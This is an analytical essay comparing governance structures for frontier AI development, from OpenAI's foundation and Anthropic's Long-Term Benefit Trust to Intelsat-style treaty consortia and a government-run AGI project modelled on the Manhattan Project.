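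In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, it decided to keep the nonprofit in control. When OpenAI completed the recapitalisation in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the new company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Ordinary shares replaced the shares with capped returns.

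The attorneys general let the change go ahead on conditions:

- The foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors.
- On safety and security questions those directors may consider only the mission, and not the stockholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. Its chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, where he may attend as an observer.
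- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including that chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice before it makes major changes to its governance.

The second condition goes well beyond Delaware's statute, because it sets a priority where the statute only requires directors to balance interests. On paper, this makes OpenAI's duty on safety stricter than the one Anthropic has under ordinary public benefit law. Its weakness is that the foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves when the change took effect, since nearly the same people sat on both boards and two independent members cannot outvote the others.

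Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it about $38 million, argued in court that its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose of his gifts. He first sued in February 2024, then withdrew the case and filed again in federal court. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury found against him on 18 May 2026. The verdict removed the largest legal threat to the new structure, but it did not show whether the foundation would use its powers.

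OpenAI may also try to reopen the settlement. One critic told Fortune he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify it should the structure hurt OpenAI's valuation in a public offering. They could refuse, but they are state officials with limited staff, and each successor will have to decide how hard to press one of the largest companies in the country.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

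Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a second body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, above its board. The trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. It owns a single Class T share, which gives it no claim on profits but lets it choose a growing number of directors. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who worked on the design called it a "modest experiment".

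Accounts of the finished structure, including those of The Tech Portal and Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), usually credit the trust with four of the seven seats. Before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors, preferred shareholders one, and the trust four, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). One of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had still not replaced him in early October. For about five months, the trust therefore lacked a majority in practice, with three directors on each side and the chief executive holding the casting vote in a tie.

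The listing may have added another obstacle. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects only three directors on its own. It nominates the seventh, who may hold the deciding vote, but the board's nominating committee must consent before that director joins or leaves. Head Topics expects the founders to control the committee, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, will sit on it. Anthropic wrote on the cover of its prospectus that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the majority, which leaves room for such a condition. If Head Topics is right, the founders can keep the trust from gaining a majority by blocking a seventh director they dislike.

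According to Legal 500, Anthropic's first confidential draft of the prospectus contained no founders' share and left control with the trust. A later draft added the share, with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no expiry date. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the change. Once most of the founders have gone, their share disappears and the board divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. The trust would then have much more power.

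#### Who can change or end the trust

The 2023 design let a supermajority of stockholders (a required share of votes above one half) change the trust, and the required share was to rise as the technology grew more powerful. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown publicly that the trustees could do anything the stockholders disliked. When loops read the company's certificate of incorporation in October 2026, it contained no clause that let stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

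Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the power to override it has moved towards people who work at the company. They probably know more about its models than outside investors do, and many of them joined because of its mission. They also hold much of their wealth in its shares.

Views differ on whether the override is a flaw. A paper discussed in Fortune argues that Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors can end the trust. Without an override, trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or pursue causes of their own, and nobody could remove them. But the override also makes the trust weakest when it opposes the most investors, which is when the public would most want the trustees to hold firm.

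#### What the trustees have done

The trust's public record consists mainly of appointments. Three directors it chose were serving at the time of the listing: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

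The trustees are also entitled to advance notice of some decisions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, so that they can act through their directors. When Anthropic adopted its scaling policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more capable models, it promised to consult the trust before the board changed the policy, though this did not give the trust a veto, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. There is no publicly known case of the trust stopping a release or removing a director over safety. This may be because management has given the trust no reason to act, or because the trust would not act even if it had one.

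### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, sought similar protection after the sale. Its founders had made the sale conditional on an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology. Google never disclosed who sat on the board. For several years the founders negotiated for legal independence, and one of their ideas was a structure like those nonprofits use. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the systems they hoped to build.

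The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks on DeepMind's independence. DeepMind had little to bargain with, because Google owned all its shares, paid for its research and had just written off about £1.1 billion of its debts. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and in 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. DeepMind's founders may have cared about independence as much as Anthropic's did, but they asked for it after selling Google the shares that carried the votes.

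### The theory of amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales gave one explanation for why such missions fade. In a 2017 paper, they argued that a company can become less ethical than most of its shareholders, which they called "amoral drift".

The argument depends on the difference between selling shares and voting them. Imagine a shareholder who would pay $1,000 to prevent a certain harm. A bidder who plans to cause the harm for profit offers her $100 more than her shares are worth. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that her shares decide whether the bid succeeds, her refusal prevents an expected harm that she values at 10 cents. She sells for the certain $100, and so does everyone else like her. Now suppose the company holds a vote on the same plan. She gets her $100 only if the plan passes, so the gain and the harm both depend on the same small chance that her vote is decisive.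 She votes no because preventing the harm is worth $1,000 to her and the plan would earn her only $100.

Anthropic has blocked this route, since no bidder can buy the founders' votes or the trust's share on the stock market. OpenAI's foundation has similar protection through its sole right to appoint directors. But the law professor Roberto Tallarita applied the idea to AI companies after OpenAI's 2023 crisis, in which nobody bought any shares. The pressure came from employees and a business partner, who could take their work and computing power elsewhere. A charter that denies votes to people who want profit can't stop them from leaving.

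Contracts add to the pressure. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets. By The Tech Portal's figures, $69.8 billion of Anthropic's committed purchases and leases falls due within twelve months. The company's cash and short-term investments at the end of September, $131.8 billion, would cover that almost twice over, so a delay of a few months would not ruin it. Over several years, though, it can meet commitments of nearly $900 billion only if sales keep growing very fast. Even directors who did not care about the share price would have to consider that.

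#### Replies to the theory

One reply is that safety may be profitable. Customers want reliable models, and Anthropic hoped that its scaling policy would start a "race to the top" in which competition pushes developers to solve safety problems. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, but much less so for a small chance of catastrophe, which would mostly harm people who are not customers. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Head Topics that the real test will come when public benefit is costly.

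Foundations in other industries offer better evidence against the theory. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark holds about 28% of the capital and 77% of the votes in the drug company Novo Nordisk. In October 2025 it insisted on renewing the board faster than the directors wanted, and the chair and six others stepped down. The company's staff did not threaten to leave with its products, and a rival could not have quickly reproduced its factories and patents. A foundation can evidently keep control of a very large company for decades and exercise that control. However, the Novo Nordisk Foundation acted to improve commercial results, so the case does not show that it would give up large profits for a mission.

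Fortune compares OpenAI's foundation to a less encouraging example, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought that company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied territories. Unilever responded by selling the business in Israel to a local licensee, who kept selling in the territories. The independent board had a written contract and sued, but Unilever controlled the assets, and the board later settled.

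### Failures of the rules and failures of people

These cases show different faults. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether better directors with the same powers would have produced a different result. Better directors might have chosen to keep OpenAI's promise to assist a safer project, but the rules were still at fault, because the charter set no firm condition for when the promise applied, named no independent judge and gave nobody the power to enforce it. OpenAI could have named an outside panel to decide when a rival qualified and bound itself by contract to accept the panel's decision.

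By WilmerHale's account, the 2023 dismissal was mainly a failure of the people involved. The board had the votes and the legal right to dismiss the chief executive. The directors would have had a better chance of making the decision last if they had completed an inquiry, prepared a successor and explained themselves to staff on the first day. They would still have faced employees with shares to sell and a partner that supplied the computing, and no wording in the nonprofit's documents could have changed that. A board that expects to overrule management someday needs computing contracts that survive a change of chief executive, and probably senior staff who have agreed beforehand to stay.

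In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, although the nonprofit's directors had full legal power to refuse it. The nonprofit kept control because public officials with authority over charities intervened. The nonprofit part of the structure thus produced the clearest success of a legal form in OpenAI's history. No charity controls Anthropic, so if its trustees and directors agreed to weaken the mission, an attorney general would have no comparable charity-law claim on the company, and stockholders who challenged the change would face the hurdles in Delaware's statute.

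Anthropic's trustees were responsible for leaving the seat empty from May. The tie rule then gave management a majority, but a better-drafted rule could have given the casting vote to the trust's remaining directors. The reported veto over the seventh director is also a fault in the rules if the trust is meant to be independent. Nobody can yet judge how the trustees would behave under real pressure. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Head Topics that the trust can hold Anthropic to account on AI safety only up to a point. That point depends largely on the terms for overriding the trustees, and outsiders can rely on those terms only if Anthropic lets them read the full agreement.

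## A consortium of allied states set up by treaty

A treaty consortium is meant to bind the government that hosts the project, which a company charter does not do. The host state becomes one member among several, and its partners get shares, votes and some of the physical equipment. The closest precedent is the satellite organisation Intelsat. MacAskill's proposal for AGI borrows much of Intelsat's early structure, including the rules that determine how much say the allies really have.

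### Why the United States shared its satellites

In the summer of 1960 AT&T, which carried nearly all international telephone calls from the United States, told the American regulator that it planned a global satellite system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the government had several reasons to prevent this. AT&T was working on satellites that move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to track them, and most of its traffic ran between America and Europe, so poor countries would have had to wait for service. The Kennedy administration wanted American satellites to serve those countries, partly to keep them from turning communist. It also wanted a quick success in a space race it was losing.

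In August 1962, Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act, which provided for the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a privately owned company with the public task of setting up a global satellite system together with other countries. COMSAT (1978) dates its formation to 1 February 1963. Telephone and telegraph carriers, including AT&T, got half of its shares and the public got the other half. Six of the fifteen directors represented the carriers, six represented the public, and the President appointed three. The carriers thus lost the chance to own the network outright but kept a stake in it.

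No ally had put serious pressure on Washington to share the system. The United States committed to sharing it before working out what sharing would mean. European governments considered threatening to build a rival, realised that they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The United States insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. It kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, where it expected Soviet delays and a demand for one vote per country.

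The result was an interim agreement of 20 August 1964. Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) counts fifteen signatories, eleven of them bound immediately. Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Members owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to what they paid towards an estimated cost of $200 million. Members could decline to pay for an overrun, but those that did lost part of their share to the members that paid. COMSAT, a private company, managed the system and hired manufacturers to build it. It also signed and voted on behalf of the United States.

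### The voting rule of 1964

Each member had as many votes as its percentage of the costs, and negotiators had based these percentages on forecasts of telephone traffic. The annex to the treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists nineteen members. The United States had 61.0%, and the fifteen European members together had 30.5%, including 8.4% for Britain and 6.1% each for France and Germany. Canada, Australia and Japan together had the remaining 8.5%.

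Forethought gives the American share of the votes as 60.1%, which can't be right. New members could take up to 17% of the votes, reducing each original member's share to as little as 83% of its opening level. An opening share of 60.1% could therefore fall to 49.9%, below the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% that Forethought reports, whereas 61.0% would fall no lower than 50.6%. The nineteen percentages in the annex also add up to exactly 100 only if the American figure is 61.0%, so two digits were probably swapped. The difference matters because the United States needs more than half the votes to be sure of winning an ordinary vote.

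The members had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, a simple majority settled ordinary questions, and the United States held a majority by itself. Fourteen kinds of decision needed more votes, including those on the type of satellite, the main budgets, large contracts, launches, charges to users and the terms for new members. For these, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5, which meant 73.5 votes were needed at the start.

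Canada, Australia and Japan could supply only 8.5 of the 12.5 extra votes, so the United States needed at least four more from Europe. Any one of Britain, France or Germany could provide them. But after 60 days without agreement, the number of extra votes required fell to 8.5 for the decisions needed to get the first global system running: the satellite type, and particular budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply all 8.5. A united Europe could therefore delay those decisions for two months but could not stop them unless one of the three took its side.

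| Decision | Votes needed at the start | Could the US pass it alone? | Could a united Europe block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Majority of votes cast | Yes | No |
| One of the fourteen kinds | 73.5 | No | Yes |
| Certain start-up decisions after 60 days | 69.5 | No | Only with Canada, Australia or Japan |

The United States could never be outvoted, because all the other members together had only 39 votes. New members, such as the Philippines, which joined in November 1966 according to the Supreme Court E-Library's *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964), gave it more partners to choose from. If newcomers had taken up their full 17%, the United States could have met even the higher margin without any votes from Europe or the original three.

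In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously, perhaps because the Americans listened or because the allies saw no point in forcing votes they would lose. Forethought concludes that weighted voting can give the United States primary control and its allies meaningful influence. The allies had real but narrow influence, since they could make the United States find a partner but could not start anything it opposed.

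### How the arrangement changed

The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. All sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans wanted to renegotiate later and the Americans wanted to put that off as long as possible. The 1964 agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and a conference soon afterwards, so that a new treaty could be in force by 1 January 1970. But the 1964 agreement stayed in force until a replacement took effect, so delay did not harm the United States.

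The conference opened in February 1969. Japan and Australia put forward a compromise in 1970, and delegates settled the text in May 1971. DIPublico's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) records that the treaty opened for signature that August. The treaty took effect in February 1973, three years late, and limited the American vote to 40% no matter how much the country used the system. COMSAT gave up its role as manager in a transition that lasted until 1979, and members got a procedure for setting up regional systems, which the interim agreement had not allowed.

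The United States had kept a promise that meant giving up control of the organisation. This is the best evidence in Intelsat's history that a dominant state will stay in a consortium on worse terms. But by 1973 the United States already had most of what it wanted. It had won the early argument over the type of satellite, and Intelsat covered the world before the Soviet Union launched Intersputnik, a small rival. A country that used an interim period to build superintelligence would have much more to give up when that period ended.

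Intelsat's near-monopoly depended heavily on American control of launches. The United States was the only member able to launch communications satellites, and a 1965 presidential directive barred it from launching systems outside Intelsat. France and Germany still had to use an American rocket for their Symphonie satellite in 1974. Europe had its own launcher by 1979 and a regional network, Eutelsat, by 1982. President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable followed in 1988.

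Competition pushed Intelsat's prices down in rich countries, and rules against price discrimination extended the lower prices to poor countries. Rich members had less reason to support the system, and after the Cold War the United States no longer needed it to win other countries' support. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001. Intelsat kept its monopoly while one member controlled a bottleneck and wanted to use it on the organisation's behalf. The nearest equivalent in AI is the supply of advanced chips, which no single country controls.

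### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's version, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026), includes a draft treaty in plain English. He expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but wants them to be concrete enough for others to criticise. He tentatively thinks an international project is the best feasible option. He has become more hesitant since first writing the note, because he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be mild and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment.

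He has two main goals. The first is for the project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI, so that it can slow down during an intelligence explosion, when even a few months could be very valuable. The second is to keep any single country from ending up in control of superintelligence. He therefore prefers a coalition of democracies, whose members would each demand checks because they fear the others.

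The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four countries that matter to chip production (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, to make it easier for China to join later, though Taiwan could invest under the name Chinese Taipei. China would not be a founder because he presumes that the United States would refuse.

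| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Reserve for all countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Buyers outside the founding group | 23% | States only, not companies or individuals |

The consortium would own the models but hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build them. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise carry out. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks a decisive lead over everyone else, with the ability to stop and start development, is worth it. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches and divided model weights to deter an American seizure.

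In his summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty is somewhat looser. It lets a member allow a training run above 10²⁷ floating-point operations (the individual calculations in training) if the consortium approves the run and checks that the model will not be able to meaningfully automate AI research. The consortium can change the threshold as algorithms improve.

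Countries outside the consortium count as "in good standing" if they verifiably keep to the same limit and do not attack members. They receive part of the profits, access to some models, trade in AI products, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. All other countries lose AI-related trade. The treaty is interim, and members must make permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

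### Whether the allies could stop anything

A simple majority would decide most questions, so the United States would decide them alone. MacAskill intends this, both to make the plan acceptable in Washington and to keep decisions quick. The allies' protection lies in a category of major decisions that need two thirds of the votes. The draft treaty puts nearly everything important there:

- which company builds AGI
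- limits on the values the company trains into it, for example a rule against loyalty to one country or person
- when to deploy a model or release its weights
- whether to hand the intellectual property to private companies
- whom to exclude from membership, and which outsiders are in good standing
- enforcement of the consortium's agreements, and amendments to the treaty

If every share carried a vote, the United States would have 52 votes out of 100 and would need nearly 15 more to reach two thirds. The other founders have exactly 15, so all nine founders together would just pass the threshold with 67. If one ally withheld its votes, the United States would usually have to find votes outside the founding group.

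But companies and individuals can buy shares without getting votes, and each share they buy raises the American percentage of the votes. The following figures are calculated only from MacAskill's equity split and are not his own. If companies buy the whole 23%, 77 votes remain. The United States has 52 of them, or 67.5%, which is enough to meet the two-thirds requirement alone. It reaches two thirds once 22% of the equity has no vote, because 52 is exactly two thirds of 78.

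The allies are worse off if the 10% reserve doesn't vote either. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so countries that only obey the training limit may have no influence. Seats on the board of governors go to countries with more than 1% of the investment, and under the proposed formula even India and China would receive only about 0.9% each from the reserve.

| Who buys the 23% | US share of votes if the reserve votes | US share if it does not |
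|---|---|---|
| States only | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| States and companies, half each | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Companies only | 67.5% | 77.6% |

The United States could have two thirds of the votes at the start even if no company ever invested. The 23% goes on sale in stages, and until the first sale only the founders and perhaps the reserve hold votes, again at most 77 in total. States would have to buy more than one percentage point before the American share fell below two thirds. By then the consortium would probably have chosen its developer and set the first limits on what the model may value.

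MacAskill's summary solves this problem by also requiring two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to any major decision. The United States would then need the support of five of its eight partners, any four of them could block a decision, and share sales would not change this. But the draft treaty's voting clause omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the votes. This looks like an oversight in a document that MacAskill describes as unfinished. It would be serious in a signed treaty, because amendments are themselves major decisions, so a United States with 67.5% of the votes could lawfully rewrite the treaty by itself.

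A two-thirds rule protects the smaller members only as long as the largest one holds well below two thirds of the votes. Drafters could fix the clause by copying the founders' test into it, or by returning to the 1964 formula, which required support beyond the largest member's own votes. If the margin stayed at 12.5 percentage points, a United States with 67.5% of the votes would need 80% and could not pass a major decision without a partner.

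### What the United States would gain by sharing AGI

MacAskill lists several reasons for the United States to join. Allies would share the cost, which he expects to reach $1 trillion for the largest training run by the end of the decade if trends continue. The other eight founders would then owe at least $150 billion for their 15%. The United States would also get secure priority access to chips, and foreign researchers who might not want to work on a purely American project that could help it dominate their own countries. Some American researchers might also be more willing to work for an international project than for their own government, and to accept strict security there.

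He also says that allies could threaten to withhold chips or the machines for making them, supply China instead, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival together, as European countries did with Airbus. He admits that such threats seem unlikely today but thinks governments would behave differently if they expected AGI soon and feared losing all power. The threats may not need to be very credible, since he asks so little of the United States.

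The argument for allies to join is that the likely alternative is an American AGI over which they have no control. Forethought adds that even a small share of the gains could be worth a great deal, which makes agreement easier than it was for satellites. Both arguments are reasonable, but they would also persuade an ally to accept shares without effective votes.

#### A telephone network needs partners

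The United States had more reason to share the system in the 1960s than it first appears. International calls required ground stations abroad, and the United States needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies. It also wanted to impress developing countries, and imposing a system on them would have done that badly.

Once it had its chips, an AGI project could earn enormous sums and do military work without any foreign partner. The United States would still want foreign customers, but it could sell to them without giving them a vote. Intelsat shows that a leading state may share a strategic technology when sharing serves its own aims. It is much weaker evidence that allies could persuade a reluctant leader to share.

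MacAskill distinguishes a situation in which American leaders expect AI to matter about as much as electricity from one in which they take an intelligence explosion seriously. He thinks the first is more probable, but that the project is more likely to come about in the second. In the second, the allies would threaten more and the US would concede more to avoid a conflict. But the US would also see much more value in keeping AGI for itself, and saving a share of the cost would hardly matter next to control of superintelligence. It's hard to say which effect would be stronger.

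#### Military value

Armed forces in the 1960s wanted satellite communications, but they could build separate systems for secret traffic. The treaty let members use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, except those that concerned launchers. This was the most sensitive technology, because launchers could also carry nuclear weapons. Even so, American arms export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems.

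Nobody could separate AGI in this way, because a model that can run a company's research can probably also plan cyberattacks and design weapons. Forethought suggests limiting membership to the Five Eyes, or giving full technical access only to a small group of founders. But the Five Eyes countries other than the United States have little control over chip production. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany have more, though sharing secrets with them is harder. MacAskill's list of founders includes these four countries despite the security problem, because of their control over chip production.

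#### Private developers

Governments did much of the early satellite research, and the US government controlled the rockets. AT&T had plans and an experimental satellite, but no global network in operation. COMSAT raised $200 million (about $2 billion in today's money), which equaled the full estimated cost of the first system.

The AI companies already have the staff, models and customers, and Anthropic now also has public shareholders. A consortium would hire one or a few of these companies and restrict the frontier work of the rest. MacAskill would let companies buy non-voting shares, partly to make the plan more acceptable to them, but he includes no compensation for a developer that loses the contract. American carriers got half of COMSAT's shares and six seats on its board, and AI companies would surely ask for something similar. Those that lost the contract would probably go to court.

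A company with the contract would gain a different kind of power, because it would employ the people who understood the models, while the governments overseeing it had only a few years' experience of AI policy. COMSAT's partners faced a milder version of this problem and took the management away from it in the 1970s. Changing managers made little difference to how the satellites worked, but it might matter more for a model that only its developer knows how to train safely.

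#### Chips from allied countries

Forethought sees US dependence on foreign suppliers as a point in favour of the consortium. The United States cannot currently replace the chipmaking machines from ASML in the Netherlands or the chips from TSMC in Taiwan. This gives the allies more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964, but it might also slow the talks, since the earlier ones moved fast partly because Europe was so weak.

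The leverage has limits. The most important supplier, TSMC, is in Taiwan, the one country MacAskill deliberately keeps out of the founding group. Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, so threatening to cut off American supplies would put their own security at risk. Forethought notes that the leverage could also end once the United States owns enough chips to develop AGI. New generations of chips soon make old ones uncompetitive, so an embargo would hurt over several years. But in an intelligence explosion that took months, the chips already installed in American data centres might be enough.

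### Belfield's allied partnership and its companions

The Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an allied project as the last of four institutions. The abbreviations in his title stand for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. All four institutions depend on control over advanced chips:

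1. Each country regulates training runs above a threshold, which he puts at 10²⁶ operations for now. Companies give notice first. Later they submit risk assessments, and eventually they need approval for both training and release.
2. An International AI Agency harmonises these rules, checks that countries follow them, and helps countries share in the benefits.
3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members export large quantities of the best chips only to countries that the agency has found compliant.
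4. The United States, its allies and the leading companies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership.

Belfield compares this partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. He ranks it first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding rivalry. He ranks it second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he says the question needs much more research.

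Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, which the American government led, with Lockheed Martin as the main contractor and allies paying for different levels of access. He acknowledges that the programme became notorious for delays and excess costs. Allies in the AI partnership would probably have no vote. The American government would inform and consult them, then make the decision itself. Belfield expects it to reject any system in which it could be deadlocked or outvoted. The computing clusters would be in the United States, under American security.

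| | Interim Intelsat | MacAskill's consortium | Belfield's partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies' formal power | Votes needed on fourteen kinds of decision | Votes on major decisions, plus founders' consent in the summary | Consultation |
| Location of key equipment | Satellites in orbit, ground stations in each country | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | US |
| Treatment of outside projects | Members commit to a single system | Members restrict frontier training | The project gets the best chips first |
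| Taiwan | Not an original member | May invest, not a founder | Partner |
| China | Not an original member | May join, not a founder | Excluded |

In Belfield's plan, the allies' influence would come from their ability to leave. If the United States ignored them, they could withdraw their money, researchers and chips, so he expects it to act in ways that most of them can accept. That is plausible in the early years, when the project needs new chips for each generation of models. But several of his rankings depend on the allies having this influence. He ranks the partnership above a national project on misuse and peacefulness mainly because more governments take part in its decisions, and partners who are only consulted can't prevent a decision they consider dangerous. Once a sufficiently capable model was running in an American cluster, the project would lose little if they left. MacAskill's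 plan would give them more influence at that point, provided that the treaty includes the founders' test and half the computing power is actually outside the United States.

Belfield's approach is gentler on private developers. He would begin with one pilot training run, increase the investment every year or two if it went well, and only then bring in the remaining projects. Companies would not face a ban, but chipmakers would sell their newest products first, or eventually only, to the partnership, and other companies would get the previous generation. Since Belfield wrote this in 2024, developers have signed computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so giving the partnership priority would mean breaking or buying out many of them.

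Belfield's other three institutions fill a gap in MacAskill's plan. MacAskill's consortium votes on which countries have kept to the training limit and punishes those that have not, so China would have to accept the judgement of its main competitors, who would benefit from excluding it. Belfield gives inspections to an agency that does not build AI, although he thinks it more likely that this agency, too, would start without China. Governments could also set up the agency and the chip agreement without a joint project, and he would start with existing national regulators and export controls. He still expects the full system to take years or decades, and points out that the nuclear agency took thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections.

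## A project owned or directed by one government

A national project gives up allied money but has a single chain of command. Belfield rated such a project as more secure than the allied partnership he proposed, and its supporters usually make security their first argument too. In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He offers this mainly as a forecast, though he also considers such a project the only sane option. The same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

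### The case for state ownership

A lead that cost hundreds of billions of dollars could disappear if a spy copied one model's weights. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably cannot keep out Chinese intelligence once stealing the weights becomes its top priority. He wants the state to vet and monitor researchers, move them into rooms built for classified work, and guard the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure a government project, claims that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories.

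The government can provide much of this protection without owning anything. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June 2026 directed national security agencies to guard private companies' frontier models and data centres. State ownership also did not keep the atomic bomb secret. Soviet spies got into Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it, and the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that key AI ideas would leak even under that level of security, as reported in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). Weights may be easier to protect than ideas, since they fill very large files and a spy can memorise an idea.

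Supporters also argue that elected officials should control a decisive weapon. Aschenbrenner asks whether anyone would give a chief executive or a nonprofit board final command of the nuclear arsenal. He says that constitutions, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed at their first test. The restraint that officers provide would weaken if obedient AI systems replaced them. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, worries more about the companies' owners than about foreign spies, and argues that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction.

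The financial argument for a government project has weakened. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, but private investors have since financed computing on a huge scale. A government's remaining advantage is access to things that investors cannot quickly buy, such as federal land, permits for power lines and first place in the queue for turbines. For example, when copper was scarce, the Manhattan Project borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the US Treasury to make magnet windings.

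Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government, with a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing. He doesn't expect the state to buy the laboratories outright. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and companies could develop civilian uses once the danger had passed. He points out that private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one. His project would therefore give private firms an unusually large role for a weapon of that kind, so it would only partly answer Ackerman's objection.

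### How the Manhattan Project worked

President Roosevelt started the Manhattan Project without a statute creating it. He relied on his war powers and on general wartime laws, including the First War Powers Act of 1941, which let the army sign contracts without the usual bidding. The Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942, and Brigadier General Leslie Groves took command the following month. He answered to a small committee of officers and scientists, and through it to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson.

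The government owned the Manhattan Project's plants and hired companies and universities to run them. DuPont designed, built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, and gave up any patents. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. About 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak. By the end of 1945 it had cost about $1.9 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, which is less than half of what Anthropic raised in its initial share offering.

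The army hid the spending in its general budget. Stimson and his colleagues briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives in February 1944 and four senators in June, so seven of the 531 members of Congress officially knew about the programme that Congress was funding. Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, had asked about the plants in 1943 and dropped the matter at Stimson's request. Aschenbrenner doesn't want to repeat this secrecy and suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials.

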